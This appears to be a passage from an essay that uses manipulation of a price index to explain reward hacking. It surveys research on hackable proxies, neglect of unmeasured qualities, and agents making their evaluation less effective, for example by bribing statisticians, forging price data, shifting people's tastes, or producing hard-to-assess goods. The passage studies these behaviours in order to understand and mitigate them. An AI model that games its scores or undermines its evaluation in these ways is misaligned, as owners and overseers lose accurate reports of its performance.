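When the optimiser can choose any plan, two objectives that each value some plans above others are unhackable only if they rank all plans identically. An imperfect proxy is therefore always hackable. A plan's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so unless the two objectives' weights point in the same direction, some small change to the plan raises one sum and lowers the other.

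Scoring an optimiser on wealth adjusted by a price index meets these conditions well enough. The state can include wealth and prices to the nearest cent, the score can be given at the end, and an optimiser that can bribe or subsidise with any probability has the required range of plans. So an index is hackable in this sense unless scores based on it rank plans exactly as true real wealth would.

But the definition also covers harmless mistakes. Suppose three plans lead to true real wealth of 100, 110 and 120, and to scores of 100, 108 and 121. The scores put the plans in the right order. A lottery with a 49 percent chance of the best plan and a 51 percent chance of the worst has an expected score of 110.3 and an expected real wealth of 109.8. The optimiser therefore prefers the lottery to the middle plan, and the owner loses 0.2 on average. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition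 may be too strict, and that a hackable objective won't necessarily lead to hacking.

They also prove that if the agent has only a finite list of plans, an imperfect but unhackable objective always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small gap in this result by excluding a special case in which the plans differ along only one dimension. A given price index may not be such an objective. But a manager who may only choose one of twenty funds, none of which can move prices, could not exploit an index.

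*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes Laidlaw and colleagues' less strict definition, which suits an owner's practical question better. It counts a proxy as hackable if the plan with the best score does worse on the true objective than some reference plan, such as holding a passive portfolio. The optimiser that spent $1.5 trillion of its $5 trillion on cutting every price to a tenth would fail this test, while one that earned 10 percent honestly and wasted 1 percent on bribes would pass. The result depends on how much the optimiser would spend to move the index, compared with what its skill earns.

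Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a result about neglect. An agent divides limited resources among several qualities, with diminishing returns to each, but its evaluation measures only some of them. If the owner gives a quality the weight w and the evaluation gives it the weight r, the agent acts as if the weight were

λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality, and (1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one,

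where λ is the extent to which the evaluation, and not the owner's real aims, drives the agent. The agent then puts less effort than it ideally should into the unmeasured qualities, and the owner is worse off.

For example, suppose an optimiser can make goods in the index cheaper, or goods outside it. The owner cares equally about both, w and r are 1, and the benefit from each is the square root of the effort spent on it. Ideally, the optimiser would split its effort equally between them. If λ is 0.5, it puts 80 percent of its effort into goods in the index, and the total benefit is 5 percent below the ideal. If λ is 0.9, it puts in 99 percent, and the benefit is 23 percent below.

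This applies well to price indexes, since none covers every good, every aspect of quality and every queue. However, the proof assumes that the agent can't change the evaluation. Wang and Huang only conjecture that above some level of capability, an agent will start using resources to make its evaluation less effective, for instance by producing things that are hard to assess. For example, a manufacturer might redesign a product so thoroughly that the agency can't compare it with the old one.

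Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information. Their proof assumes that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about the others, or only about those in the same group. Real wealth doesn't fit this assumption, because if two worlds differ only slightly in the price of bread, knowing how good one is tells you roughly how good the other is. But they are right that a designer who can fix each loophole after finding it may still be unable to list them all in advance.

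Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a crude objective can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This is a reason to limit the optimiser's capabilities instead of trying to perfect the index. Another way to limit an agent is to penalise it for departing from safe behaviour. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in grid worlds and found many cases where no size of penalty would favour truly better behaviour over both the safe behaviour and the hack. A penalty for departing from past practice would apply to a new way of baking bread as well as a new way of bribing statisticians.

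### The case for a true cost-of-living index

The best argument that some index does resist manipulation starts from the definition of the cost of living. Let e(p, u) be the least a household must spend at prices p to reach a standard of living u. The true index is

P* = e(p₁, u) / e(p₀, u),

and it falls only if the household can live as well for less. A forged price list has no effect on what anyone needs to spend. Subsidising one brand in a few sampled shops has almost none. A thinner jacket lining, a long queue or an empty shelf raises the true index, because the household needs more money to make up for it. The optimiser could lower P* only by making life cheaper, so the designer would seem to have nothing to fear.

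This claim is slightly too strong even in theory. A month-long subsidy lowers P* for that month, so an optimiser scored during that month can still gain from it. Like any price index, P* would also fall in a depression that lowered prices. Averaging over several years would reduce the effect of a short subsidy, but not that of a long depression.

The more serious problem is that nobody can observe P*. To calculate it, an economist would need to know people's preferences, which their purchases reveal only partly. If the household in the earlier bread and fuel example would divide its budget the same way at any income, the true index lies between the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes, so the score on $1,000 could be anything from 1,000 to 1,273. But real households spend a larger share of their budgets on luxuries as they get richer. Fox and colleagues explain that the true index then depends on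 how a household would divide its spending if prices changed but its standard of living didn't, which no survey records. They add that an index for households with different preferences may not be right for any of them.

Many things that affect people's standard of living have no price. Suppose a factory makes goods 1 percent cheaper but pollutes the air, and households would give up 2 percent of their budgets to have clean air again. The recorded index falls by 1 percent while the true cost of living rises by about 1 percent. An economist could estimate the value of clean air and add it to the index, but the optimiser could then try to influence the estimate.

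The optimiser could also change people's preferences. Suppose its advertising convinces them that a $4 ready meal is as good as a $40 restaurant dinner. If the index allows for changed tastes, it records a 90 percent fall in the cost of dinner although no price has changed. If it keeps the old tastes, it measures the cost of living by preferences people no longer have. Farquhar and colleagues treat preferences as another delicate part of the world, and would use the preferences people would have had without the agent's influence, which the designer would also have to estimate.

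The argument still gives a good definition of what the optimiser should be scored on. A designer could build this definition into the objective by telling the optimiser to maximise W/P* and treat all price data as evidence about P*. Everitt and colleagues call this approach direct learning. Such an optimiser would have no reason to forge price data, since forgery wouldn't change P* and could only make the evidence less useful.

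But direct learning depends heavily on the designer's assumptions about how the evidence relates to P*. Because nobody observes P*, no amount of data can show that those assumptions are wrong. If they overstate the value of a fourth camera lens, the optimiser could put four lenses on every phone and conclude from them that it had lowered everyone's cost of living.
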